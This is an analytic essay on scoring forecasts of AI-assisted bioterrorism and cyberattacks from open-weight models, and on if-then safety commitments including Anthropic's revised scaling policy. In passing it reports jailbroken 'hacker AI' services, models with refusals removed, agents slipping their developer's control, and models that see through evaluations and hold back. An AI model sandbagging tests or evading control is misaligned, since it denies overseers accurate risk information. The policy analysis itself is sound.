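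The two forecasts can be compared only if they cover the same period and the same condition. If the worried forecaster's 15% applies only once open-weight models reach a stated level, the quarters before that don't count for or against her, and the sceptic gets no credit for them. It is therefore a mistake to count the quiet months of 2023 and 2024 against Dario Amodei, because his written testimony was about systems two to three years away.

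A sceptic who gives no number can't be scored. "Not yet" might mean a 2% chance of an attack each quarter or a 14% chance, and at 14% the sceptic barely disagrees with the worried forecaster. If it means 0%, the penalty for a single attack is infinite.

An older forecast shows that a sceptic can earn credit, though the result depends on what counts as the event. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) reports that experts in a 2005 survey by the US senator Richard Lugar put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. Peter Bergen says in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026) that terrorists after 9/11 only experimented with crude weapons of low lethality. A sceptic who had said 10% in 2005 would have beaten the experts by 0.59 on the logarithmic score if crude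 attempts don't count as attacks, and lost to them by 1.61 if they do.

Bergen does not think this record should reassure anyone now, because AI and synthetic biology will probably let terrorists create pathogens that earlier militants could not. He also takes the warnings more seriously because they come from AI executives rather than politicians. That is a weak reason, since executives have commercial interests. But he is right that the record from before capable models existed describes a different situation.

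### Comparing annual risks of 0.3% and 1.5%

Quiet periods are worth far less when both forecasters think the event is rare. In the Forecasting Research Institute's first survey, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists. Treat the two figures as rival claims about the same year. The likelihood ratio for a year without an epidemic is then:

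(1 − 0.015) / (1 − 0.003) = 0.985 / 0.997 ≈ 0.988

Each quiet year multiplies the odds on the higher-risk claim by 0.988. Someone who began at 50% would be at 49.7% after one quiet year and 47% after ten.

| What happens | Effect on the odds between 0.3% and 1.5% |
|---|---|
| One quiet year | 1.01 to one in favour of 0.3% |
| Ten quiet years | 1.13 to one in favour of 0.3% |
| About 190 quiet years | Ten to one in favour of 0.3% |
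| One epidemic | Five to one in favour of 1.5% |

A single epidemic would cancel the credit from about 133 quiet years, so the absence of an epidemic so far earns almost no credit against someone who put the yearly risk at 1.5%. This doesn't help the restriction side much either. If nearly two centuries without an epidemic could make a claim only somewhat unlikely, the claim needs support beyond the fact that it hasn't been refuted.

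JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the Pentagon, studied this problem for terrorism in *Rare Events* (2009). It concluded that nobody can validate a predictive model of a rare event that has never happened, and that people should not rely on unvalidated models. The panel saw some promise in methods from other fields, such as seismology, that estimate the chance of large, rare events from small, common ones. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012) used statistics to forecast whether another attack on the scale of 9/11 would happen within ten years. Such a forecast assumes that future attacks will follow the pattern of past ones, and the two sides disagree about whether AI will change that pattern.

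### Few attempts

An AI model can be dangerous for years without leading to an attack if hardly anyone tries to misuse it. Luca Righetti of GovAI, a research institute for AI policy, modelled the risk from what he calls lone wolves, meaning individuals or groups of up to five people who are not acting for a state or terrorist organisation. He multiplied estimates of how many people could make a virus, how many of them would try in a given year, how often they would get past the authorities, and how often a release would start an epidemic, which he defined as more than 10,000 deaths.

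Righetti then supposed that AI crossed two thresholds. A randomised trial would have to show that it enabled a further 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make influenza virus, and an expert panel would have to judge AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory.

| | Without that help from AI | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (range 0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (range 0.15% to 13%) |
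| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The ranges are so wide that the top of the first is above the central estimate of the second. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave somewhat lower figures, with the yearly chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6%.

Righetti assumes that about one release in five "takes off", so his 1.0% implies roughly a 5% yearly chance that somebody releases a virus. At that rate, there would be about a 60% chance of a decade with no release, even if AI had crossed both thresholds and nobody had done anything about it. A decade with no release is therefore the most likely outcome on both the sceptical and the worried view.

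### Poor detection

Investigators may also fail to notice that a model helped. In 2025 police in India investigated an alleged plot in which a doctor and others used chatbots and AI search tools to learn how to make ricin, a poison. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, which summarises an article in The Guardian, reports that it is unclear whether the answers helped them. In Montreal, police arrested a teenager in late August on suspicion of planning a school attack and alleged that he used AI to plan it. ICCT's *Tell me how to make a bomb*, an article on terrorist use of chatbots, notes that the details are still secret.

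Some attackers hide from model providers by using other people's exposed AI models. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) explains that this keeps them anonymous and avoids account bans. The security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and in the summer of 2026 it caught a tool that searches for exposed models and uses them to plan break-ins. Symantec saw the instructions only because the operators happened to send them to the decoy.

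If investigators recognise only half of all serious attacks as AI-assisted, the sceptic's 2% becomes a 1% chance of a *recorded* attack, and the worried forecaster's 15% becomes 7.5%. A quiet quarter then adds only 0.07 to the sceptic's lead, while a recorded attack still subtracts 2.01. The sceptic now needs 30 quiet quarters instead of 15 to stay ahead after one recorded attack.

### Precautions change the record

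Quiet years are hardest to interpret when people acted on the warning. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at only 0.4% if governments and companies also took precautions. Someone who thinks AI has changed nothing (0.3%) therefore expects almost the same record as someone who thinks AI has made the virus widely accessible and precautions are holding (0.4%). They disagree about how dangerous the models are, but a quiet year has a likelihood ratio of 0.999 between their views, so it would take about 2,300 quiet years to reach odds of ten to one.

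Developers also can't count the attacks they prevent. In September 2026, Anthropic reported five cases in which researchers in unnamed countries had tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins. Digi24 describes one that involved planning mutations to help a severe bird flu virus spread between mammals. Legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic stopped a weapons project or a vaccine project.

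Forecasters can easily abuse the argument from precautions by crediting any year without an attack to safeguards. They can avoid this by giving two estimates in advance, one with safeguards and one without, as the Forecasting Research Institute's experts did. Open-weight models also provide a check, because users can remove their refusals. If refusals were the main thing preventing attacks, attacks should become more common as open-weight models catch up. The check is only partial because other precautions would still apply, such as the new US rules on ordering synthetic DNA reported in Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. Those rules should lower the risk, and they will also make future years without attacks weaker evidence that models are harmless.

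### Evidence that comes before an attack

Several more likely events usually have to happen before a rare attack can. Attackers need a motive, the ability and an opportunity, and JASON recommended building reliable models of small, testable parts of that process. For open-weight models, the testable parts include what knowledge a model contains, how much it helps people in a laboratory and whether criminals use it.

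| Evidence | Time it took | Shift in the odds | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year without an epidemic | One year | 1.01 to one | Whether epidemics follow |
| AI matching virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | One test | At least four to one | How fast models gain knowledge |
| Active Site's laboratory trial | Eight weeks | About 2.5 to one | Whether models help novices |

The experts' median answers implied at most a 20% chance that AI would match the virologists by early 2026. That single result would have favored a forecaster who had said 80% over the experts by at least four to one, nearly as much as an epidemic would have.

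The figure for the trial comes from the nine people who completed all three core tasks, four with language models and five without. The groups were almost the same size, so if models made no difference, each successful participant had about a 50% chance of coming from the group with models. If models doubled the success rate, that chance was about 67%. The split of four and five is about 2.5 times as probable if models made no difference as it is if they doubled the success rate. That is modest evidence, but the odds on the epidemic claims would take about 74 quiet years to move as far. A trial ten times as large with the same split would have given a ratio of almost 8,000 to one.

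A trial can also show why people fail, which affects how long "not yet" is likely to last. Researchers at SecureBio and RAND read the transcripts of participants' conversations with the models. According to Homeland Security Newswire, they found that the models often gave incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. Better models would probably make fewer of those mistakes, but they can do less about a participant's unsteady pipetting. The trial is therefore stronger evidence for the sceptic's view of 2025 models than of later ones.

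Criminal use is the most direct of the three kinds of evidence, and some has now been reported. On 13 November 2026 the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August. ARTEX is an open-source platform that directs language models through the stages of a break-in. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that some attackers gained privileged access in under three hours, and that attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. On the systems the FBI analysed, attackers used DeepSeek's Flash models most, because these models were capable and fairly cheap, and had no visible guardrails against requests presented as security testing.

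This fits Joshua Saxe's prediction that attackers would automate their work with models like these in 2026, though perhaps not for the reason he gave. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, but ARTEX also connects to outside services, so some attackers may have paid for access. In that case, the lack of guardrails mattered more than the open weights.

Advertising by criminals is much weaker evidence. Researchers at the security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University in Russia examined the leaked source code of a "hacker AI" service, one of several that sellers offered for $60 to $700. The service was an ordinary open model from the French company Mistral, told to pretend it had no restrictions. It mostly repeated public articles, according to Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700*. Of more than 4,000 registered users, about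 200 had paid. Only five of the 55 AI-assisted cases the researchers reviewed involved models acting entirely or almost entirely on their own, and some of those were legal security work or tests that went wrong.

None of this evidence can settle the final question alone. A trial helps estimate one input in Righetti's model, how many people could make a virus, but not how many would try. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how such an attack may occur, but nobody can check their claims about the attack until one happens, which is too late to help estimate that number.

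### Scott Alexander's case for waiting

Waiting could be the right policy even if quiet years prove little. The blogger Scott Alexander argued for waiting in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten in August 2026. He describes himself as neutral on open weights and doubts they can last in the long run, so his argument is mainly about timing.

Alexander thinks that voters hate paying to prepare for a disaster but love reacting to one, and he cites 9/11, COVID and the attack on Hugging Face. He concludes that people who worry about AI should spend political effort on prevention only where waiting for the first small disaster would be too late. He thinks this applies to a takeover by superintelligent AI, because a clever adversary would hide its intentions until it could win, but not to misuse by criminals.

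He thinks hacking would do billions of dollars of damage, and governments would then act unless defenders using AI made that unnecessary. Bioterrorism frightens him more, but he points out that most bioterrorists are very bad at it. The median death toll in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero, and classic agents such as anthrax and ricin don't spread from person to person as pandemic viruses do. He argues that AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so an anthrax campaign that would have killed one person will kill two. He expects the government to "go into panic mode and ban everything" at that point.

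He also thinks open-weight models are worth protecting because they are the only AI that users can really own, and that their supporters deserve a chance to show that defenders can cope. He believes that trying to ban the models in advance would fail and use up all the political goodwill that people who worry about AI have.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the US think tank CSIS, predicts that AI's effect on extremists will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", though it also predicts that the most important uses will include propaganda and recruitment, which don't require a laboratory.

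Alexander gives the strongest counterargument himself. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be no attack in the short time it takes AI to go from doubling an attacker's effectiveness to multiplying it by a thousand. He replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone should get people's attention.

How worrying this is depends on two numbers that nobody knows. If attacks with a model's help occur at random at a steady rate, the chance of having none during the interval is e^(−rate × length):

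| Attacks a year with a model's help | No warning in a one-year interval | No warning in a three-year interval |
|---|---|---|
| One every two years | 61% | 22% |
| One | 37% | 5% |
| Two | 14% | 0.2% |

If ability rises slowly and there are a couple of attacks a year, Alexander is almost certainly right that a warning will come. If ability rises quickly and attacks stay rare, a warning is more likely not to come. Recent releases suggest that ability doesn't always rise in small steps. GLM-5.2 wrote no full exploits on ExploitBench in June 2026, and two months later GLM-5.3 wrote 50 in 410 attempts. That jump was in hacking rather than biology, but it shows that one release can skip the stage at which attackers are only slightly better.

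His reply about hacking assumes that alarm over one danger leads to action on another. That is possible, since a ban on releasing weights would cover both. But the response to the cases so far has been slower and narrower than a panic. *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (YAC News, 2026) reports that the state sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face, claiming that the company had lost control of its agents at least 80 times in testing. That attack came from a closed developer's agents, so it gave no reason to ban open weights. After the ARTEX break-ins, the FBI told organisations to apply its recommended defences.

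A warning also has to come while people can still act on it. The developer of ARTEX made its code unavailable on 8 October, but copies kept spreading, and by early November researchers had found more than 1,600 exposed control panels. A ban on open weights after the first deaths would likewise not stop models already released from spreading, so Alexander's plan works only if the last model released before the ban is not very dangerous.

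Reactions can go badly wrong too. Bergen's example is the 2003 US invasion of Iraq, which fear of unconventional weapons led to after 9/11, even though the weapons were not there. Alexander partly concedes this when he writes that people tend to overreact. Someone who values open weights could reasonably prefer a narrow rule written calmly to a sweeping one written after a massacre.

### Ryan Greenblatt's 100,000 deaths a year

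Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, also decided against campaigning to stop open releases, although he thinks they could kill a great many people. He wrote *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. His estimate applies to open-weight models that can significantly help people make and use biological or similar weapons if they have basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. He compares a world with such models to one where all models this capable are closed and have good safeguards.

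He thinks the difference is perhaps 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, mostly from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. He also worries that a widely reported attack could inspire imitators, as mass shootings do. He says the estimate is very uncertain because it depends on how many slightly competent bioterrorists exist.

Other estimates are lower, mostly because they cover different things:

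| Estimate | Added yearly chance | Added deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's median expert | 1.2 points, for an epidemic killing over 100,000 | At least 1,200 |
| Righetti | About 0.85 points, for an epidemic started by a lone wolf | 12,000 |
| Greenblatt | Somewhat more than 0.1 points, for a pandemic like COVID-19 | Around 100,000 |

Greenblatt gives the smallest chance and the largest death toll because he has a much bigger pandemic in mind. Righetti leaves out larger groups and states, and says his figure may be closer to a lower bound on the total biological risk. A reader replied to Greenblatt that epidemics killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population a year between 1900 and 2023, or about 2.4 million people a year at today's population. Even 100,000 extra deaths a year would be hard to find in the historical record, because they would add only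 about 4% to an average that a few huge pandemics dominate.

Greenblatt estimates that releasing such a model would cause $100 billion to $1 trillion of damage a year. He doubts that publishing the weights would add that much more to the economy than offering the same model through a service with safeguards, so he thinks a release would do more harm than good, leaving other considerations aside. He says a company that released one on its own authority would be taking "a unilateral and aggressive action".

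One reason Greenblatt doesn't oppose release is a different risk, AI takeover, which he puts at roughly 30%. He expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average across the possible futures. Open weights let researchers outside the big companies study and modify capable models, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt thinks these benefits probably reduce takeover risk enough to outweigh the deaths from biological attacks. He also thinks that fighting supporters of open weights would have significant political downsides. But he won't campaign for release either, because many people would die and the benefit is uncertain.

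The result depends almost entirely on Greenblatt's view of takeover. An expected loss of 20% of the world's population is about 1.6 billion people, so a year of open release would break even if it reduced that loss by one part in 16,000. Someone who thinks AI will kill 0.1% of humanity in expectation would need a reduction of more than 1%, and it is much harder to believe that a bit of extra research and publicity would achieve that. Greenblatt acknowledges that he hasn't fully justified the size of the benefit. Readers who reject his takeover estimate but accept his figure for biological attacks should conclude that release is a mistake.

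He names several developments that would turn him against open release: models that speed up progress in AI algorithms by about 50%, models that can copy themselves and survive without human help, and models that significantly accelerate research into new biological weapons. He is less sure about the last than about the first. Even then, he doubts that campaigning against it would be worthwhile, because he expects most large companies and governments to decide on their own to stop releasing weights.

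### When waiting makes sense

Greenblatt's figure applies only to models above his threshold, and nobody has shown that an open-weight model has crossed it. In 2025 he thought there was perhaps a 35% chance that o3, used skilfully, had reached the level in companies' safety policies. The result of Active Site's trial, which included o3, is a good reason to lower that number. But open-weight models have since caught up with o3 on virology questions, and the next ones will be better.

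If a model is above the threshold, each year of waiting to restrict it leads to an expected 1,200, 12,000 or 100,000 deaths, depending on which estimate is right. If it isn't, withholding the weights for a year deprives users and researchers of the model's benefits for that year. Developers can correct that second mistake by releasing the weights later, but they can't correct the first because released weights can't be recalled.

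Waiting is therefore easiest to defend before a model is released, if it is for a specific result expected by a specific date. Active Site's participants needed eight weeks, and open-weight models lagged closed ones by roughly four to eight months in 2026, so researchers could test a closed model's effect on novices before an open-weight model matched it, if they started promptly and recruited enough people. *Some thoughts on open-source AI* is a forum post whose author is mostly relaxed about open models but wanted them to stay a year or two behind. If they seemed to be catching up, the author would favour a mandatory period in which defenders could use a model before developers published its weights.

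NTIA's 2024 advice to monitor was reasonable in principle, because it named things to look for. Waiting for an attack as proof of the risk is harder to defend. If AI has raised the yearly risk of an epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%, that attack would take about 67 years to arrive on average, and it would kill more than 100,000 people.

Some precautions can be taken before the argument is settled. Greenblatt thinks proper checks on DNA orders could remove most of the risk at this level of ability, and that developers who publish weights should at least leave virology data out of training. He guesses filtering the data would cut the risk by a factor of two or three, though a determined user could add it back. Neither measure stops anyone from publishing weights, so a sceptic loses little by accepting them.

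## Commitments that could prove each side wrong

People who want limits on open-weight models and people who say "not yet" to them rarely say what result would change their position. Either side could fix this by writing that result down in advance. Outsiders can check such a commitment only if it has five parts.

| Part | Question it answers | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | What will people observe? | "Sufficiently capable" could describe almost any model |
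| Threshold | Which result counts? | Signatories of the industry letter can call any harm too small |
| Date | By when? | Gopal's team can always point to the next model |
| Judge | Who decides? | Each side marks its own work |
| Consequence | What will the loser then do? | A government can "consider" acting, as NTIA advised, and do nothing |

A good forecast has a measure, a threshold, a date and a judge. Adding a consequence makes it a commitment, and the consequence is the hardest part to get anyone to write down.

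### Karnofsky's if-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop a version of this idea for AI companies in 2023 and explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises to have safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, and to delay the model if the safeguards are not ready.

In his main example, the tripwire is a model that can advise an attacker well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. In his notes, the attacker might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and a "substantial" chance might be more than 10%. Once a model reached the tripwire, its developer could offer it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and would have to store the weights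 where terrorists were very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that could not do both should not deploy the model or even store it.

This example has a measure, a consequence and most of a threshold, though Karnofsky did not specify how much damage counts as catastrophic. It has no date, and the developer would judge itself until outside auditors and regulators took over, which Karnofsky hoped would happen within a few years.

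He thought this kind of commitment could appeal to people who disagree about the danger. Those who expect the capability soon can expect safeguards soon, while sceptics who don't expect it soon, or at all, give up very little by signing because they expect to do little more than run the tests.

Open weights make the "then" part of an if-then commitment harder. Karnofsky saw a case for banning the release of weights for any model that reaches the tripwire, but added that some risks might justify better safeguards on closed models without justifying the loss of an open one. Tse and colleagues are stricter with open-weight models than with closed ones. They sort models into green, yellow and red zones, for full release, staged or restricted release, and suspended release. To place a model, they weigh its abilities, its likely users and attackers, and how well society could cope, and recommend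 "holistic judgment" over a separate test for each factor. This is sensible advice for a developer, but two people could put the same model in different zones and neither could show that the other was wrong.

That December, Karnofsky (2024) proposed more tripwires in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, which listed six capabilities that might deserve advance preparation.

By then the leading developers had adopted similar rules. Under OpenAI's framework at the time, the company could not deploy a model that still rated "high" after safeguards, or keep developing one that still rated "critical". Google DeepMind had listed dangerous levels of capability but had not decided which safeguards each one required. Anthropic had published the first such framework in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since published their own, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s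 RSP v3.0*.

### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published a third version of the policy without that promise.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Third, some of the strictest safeguards were probably beyond any single company. For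 example, RAND describes its highest standard for protecting weights as "currently not possible".

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that binding commitments were harder to get right than he had thought. He had imagined a single line that a company would cross early enough to prevent harm but late enough to convince governments. Instead, Anthropic spent over nine months in a grey zone, unable to make a strong case that the risk from its models was either low or high. He expected most people to see a pause in that zone as a false alarm.

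Williams and Freund of GovAI point out that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare a threshold reached, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause.

Critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company so that it could not back out later. The commenter argued that people who can change a commitment at any time have not committed to anything. Karnofsky replied that he had always presented these commitments as a route to regulation and had generally discussed escape clauses.

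He is right about his own writing. His 2024 primer suggested letting a company stop complying if a rival that ignored the rules was close to building a better model. Anthropic had such a clause too. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", and a later version covered any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. But Anthropic did not invoke the clause, and it withdrew the pledge before the clause's condition was met. It writes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that the situation it fears, in which a cautious developer stops while others race ahead, "has not yet arisen".

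Anthropic now makes a narrower promise. It will delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace its whole research staff or help to double the pace of AI progress, in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, but it cannot yet make a strong case that its own is safe. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that theirs is safe, and Anthropic's safeguards are worse than theirs. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. It revised its definition of "highly capable" in April and July, and wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

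This is good evidence that a company can revoke a promise that it alone judges and enforces. It is weaker evidence against if-then commitments in general, because Anthropic kept part of its promise. It applied its Level 3 protections in May 2025, says their cost was reasonable, and has promised to maintain them whatever its rivals do. Keeping the promise it dropped could have made it lose its place at the frontier. People who draft commitments about open weights should therefore choose consequences that the losing side can accept, and should have an outside party decide who has lost.

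### What the openness side would accept as evidence

The clearest standard of proof from supporters of open weights is in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). The article argues that developers should be free to release powerful open models by default, and that governments should restrict them only if the risk is unacceptable and a less burdensome measure would not reduce it. It also argues that evidence for any restriction should meet "a minimum threshold of confidence". It treats risk as the product of the probability of harm, its size and the confidence in those estimates, so a prediction of severe harm counts for little if it is mostly a guess.

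It does not say how much confidence is enough, which matters a great deal. If a repeat of Active Site's laboratory trial, with groups of the same size, found the five-fold uplift that forecasters were asked to imagine (25% against 5%), the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.7-fold to 13-fold.

| Possible standard | Would the five-fold result meet it? |
|---|---|
| 95% confidence that models help novices at all | Yes |
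| 95% confidence that models at least double success | Just short |
| Scientific consensus that the danger is real | Probably not |
| A documented attack | No |

AI Frontiers seems to want something near the bottom of the table. It cites the lack of scientific consensus about AI's real-world effects, and compares limits on AI with limits on speech or groceries, which it says people would not accept without "specific and compelling evidence of harm". If limits require consensus, they may never be allowed, since Ziosi and colleagues find that technology is changing too fast for a stable consensus on managing these risks to form.

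But AI Frontiers asks for much less evidence when the measure is mild. It would let governments, if necessary, require developers to get an outside evaluation before release, send the findings to bodies such as CAISI or AISI, and explain in writing why they decided to release. It notes that healthcare, finance and transport already work in a similar way. One consistent reading is that stricter measures should require more evidence. On that reading, a five-fold result would easily justify mandatory testing, though not a ban. The openness side could say so now, before anybody runs the trial.

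### Six commitments as illustrations

The commitments below are inventions to show the form, and nobody on either side has agreed to them. Advocates do not control releases, so all they can promise is to change what they support. For the restriction side:

| Measure | Threshold | Date | Judge | What advocates would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A repeat of the novice trial with the best open-weight models, refusals removed | The whole 95% interval for the uplift is below 2 | End of 2027 | A statistician both sides choose | Drop any proposed biological limit on models no more capable than those in the trial |
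| AISI's lag in cyber ability | At least nine months, on both the short tasks and the simulated network | AISI's last measurement of 2027 | AISI | Drop proposals for a compulsory delay before release on cyber grounds |
| Serious cyberattacks where investigators examined the attackers' systems | Privately run open-weight models did most of the work in under 10% of at least 30 cases | End of 2028 | A panel, with half named by each side | Stop citing cybercrime as a reason for stricter rules on open models than closed ones |

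And for the openness side:

| Measure | Threshold | Date | Judge | What advocates would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same novice trial | At least a five-fold uplift, with the whole 95% interval above 2 | End of 2027 | The same statistician | Accept compulsory outside testing before release |
| AISI's Zero Energy network, with the router mistake corrected | An open-weight model takes it over in at least five of ten attempts | End of 2027 | AISI | Accept a three-month delay, with early access for defenders, for later models at least as capable |
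| The same cyberattacks | Privately run open-weight models did most of the work in over half of at least 30 cases | End of 2028 | The same panel | Accept compulsory tests of deliberately harmful versions, like those OpenAI ran on gpt-oss |

Each side could plausibly lose on most of these commitments. A lag of nine months is within the range that AISI found for most of 2025. GPT-6 Astra, which solved Zero Energy, came out in September 2026. If the four-to-seven-month lag that AISI measured in 2026 also applied to it, an open-weight model would match it between January and April 2027.

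The cyberattack measure excludes cases reported by AI companies, since those reports would miss attacks that used downloaded models. The FBI's work on the ARTEX break-ins shows that investigators can sometimes find out which models attackers used. Investigators would also have to establish whether the attackers ran the models privately or paid for them as a service.

The novice trial would have to be much larger than Active Site's, which had 76 or 77 people per group. If 6% of each group succeeded and models made no difference, it would take about 500 people per group to have an 80% chance of getting the whole interval for the ratio of success rates below 2. With easier tasks and a 30% success rate, about 75 people per group would be enough. But no group can succeed five times as often as one with a 30% success rate, so that trial could never trigger the openness side's commitment. To test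 both commitments in one trial, the two sides would have to recruit about a thousand people or agree on a different measure.

Many results would not require either side to change its position. If the measured uplift were three-fold, for example, the restriction side could keep its proposal and the openness side could keep opposing it. Even so, a test that only sometimes settled the argument would be better than the present situation.

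### When models outgrow the test or see through it

Any test in a commitment may be out of date before the deadline, and Zero Energy is already too easy for closed models. A trial of novices doesn't become outdated in the same way because it measures people. But its result applies only to the models they used, so the restriction side's biological concession above covers only models no more capable than those in the trial.

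Karnofsky's primer describes an experiment whose results would stay relevant much longer. Researchers let one group of novices message a human expert instead of a model, and give the other group no expert. If the first group still cannot do the work, the idea that a model could turn novices into weapon-makers by advising them becomes much less plausible, however good models become at giving advice. If novices do very well with an expert, the openness side can no longer rely on the difficulty of hands-on work. In 2024 Karnofsky wrote that similar efforts were under way, but that the details could not yet be shared publicly. This test might shift both sides' views more than another trial of this year's models would.

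Tse and colleagues raise a different problem, that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model that held back during a test would seem less dangerous than it is, and the error would weaken the restriction side's case. Testers can reduce this risk by modifying open-weight models to bring out their worst behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls such tests a crucial step before an open release and recommends giving auditors full access to the model. A reassuring result should therefore count only if the testers had that access and made a serious attempt to get the most out of the model. AISI's measurements of the lag would not qualify as they stand, because it made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models.

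### Gaming and the choice of judge

A threshold gives people an incentive to get a result on the side that suits them. Karnofsky saw this inside Anthropic and worried that staff who found a rule unreasonable would follow its wording and ignore its purpose. A developer could train a model to score just below the limit. In the novice trial, somebody who wanted a finding of no uplift could choose tasks so hard that nobody in either group succeeded. Active Site registered its main measure in advance, which limits this kind of manipulation. Requiring a narrow interval also helps, since a trial with almost no successes can't produce one.

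Finding impartial judges is a bigger difficulty. Developers pay for some of the research, and the governments behind AISI and CAISI want their own countries to do well in AI. *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), from the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, supports testing models above a capability threshold and exempting small developers, but warns that AI labs should not set the thresholds alone. It adds that a rich lab can afford to comply with such rules more easily than a small open-source team.

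Anthropic has written fairly strict rules for the outside reviewers of its risk reports. Neither the reviewing organisation nor its reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers may not have close personal relationships with Anthropic's staff, and their organisation should not depend entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies. Reviewers may publish their criticisms. However, Anthropic has to commission a full review only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or if the trust that helps oversee the company requests one.

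Both sides could apply the rules on conflicts of interest to every result that triggers a commitment. Letting each side name half of a panel would keep either side from choosing all the judges, though it wouldn't make them neutral. A deadlock would void the commitment, so the two sides should also agree on someone to break ties.

### The cost of losing

A mistaken concession by the restriction side is harder to reverse, because nobody can recall released weights, whereas a government can abolish pointless tests. AISI notes that sites can stop offering downloads of a dangerous model and developers can release a safer replacement, but these measures only slow the spread. The restriction side can therefore reasonably ask for a stricter standard before it concedes, which is why the illustration requires the whole interval to be below 2. The openness side can reply that a lost year of research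 and competition is also hard to recover, though that loss is usually smaller than a catastrophe.

Naming terms also weakens an advocate's bargaining position. If a campaigner says that a five-fold uplift would justify testing, opponents will ask why three-fold is not enough, and her allies may accuse her of giving ground. Changing the terms later can be worse, as Anthropic found. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, examined how far the company had broken its promises or benefited from people's trust in them. Karnofsky wrote that he would have proposed a far less ambitious policy in 2023 if he had thought every revision would look dishonourable. Punishing every revision may therefore lead to vaguer promises.

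Expiry dates would help, because an advocate whose commitment ends in December 2027 can write a new one in 2028 without breaking the old one. The two sides could also sign at the same time, each on condition that the other does, much as Anthropic's promises to delay depend on what its competitors are doing. A neutral body could keep the terms private until both sides are ready.

Signing in advance also avoids arguments from hindsight. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes that companies pause because models have now reached or nearly reached the tripwires those companies would have written in 2020, such as an AI that appears to deceive people. This may be a fair complaint about shifting standards, but no company signed those tripwires in 2020, and they are easy to choose now that we know what models went on to do.

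### Joint research by opponents

In an adversarial collaboration, a method that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman championed, people who disagree design a study together and agree beforehand on what each result would mean, often with a neutral arbiter. The method suits this dispute because each side would otherwise attack the design of any trial it lost. Supporters of open weights could insist on a fair comparison group with only internet access, for instance, and supporters of restrictions could insist on models without refusals.

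Modest evidence suggests that shared results bring opinions together. Parry and colleagues found that forecasters' estimates of the risk of an outbreak fell into a notably narrower range after they learned the result of Active Site's trial and saw one another's predictions. Some of this may be conformity. The forecasters also agreed closely about a repeat of the trial in 2026. Half of them expected between 6% and 7.5% of the novices with models to succeed, far below the 25% in the five-fold case. If those forecasts are right, supporters of open weights risk little by signing the first commitment, though Parry and colleagues note that models have been beating most near-term forecasts on written tests.

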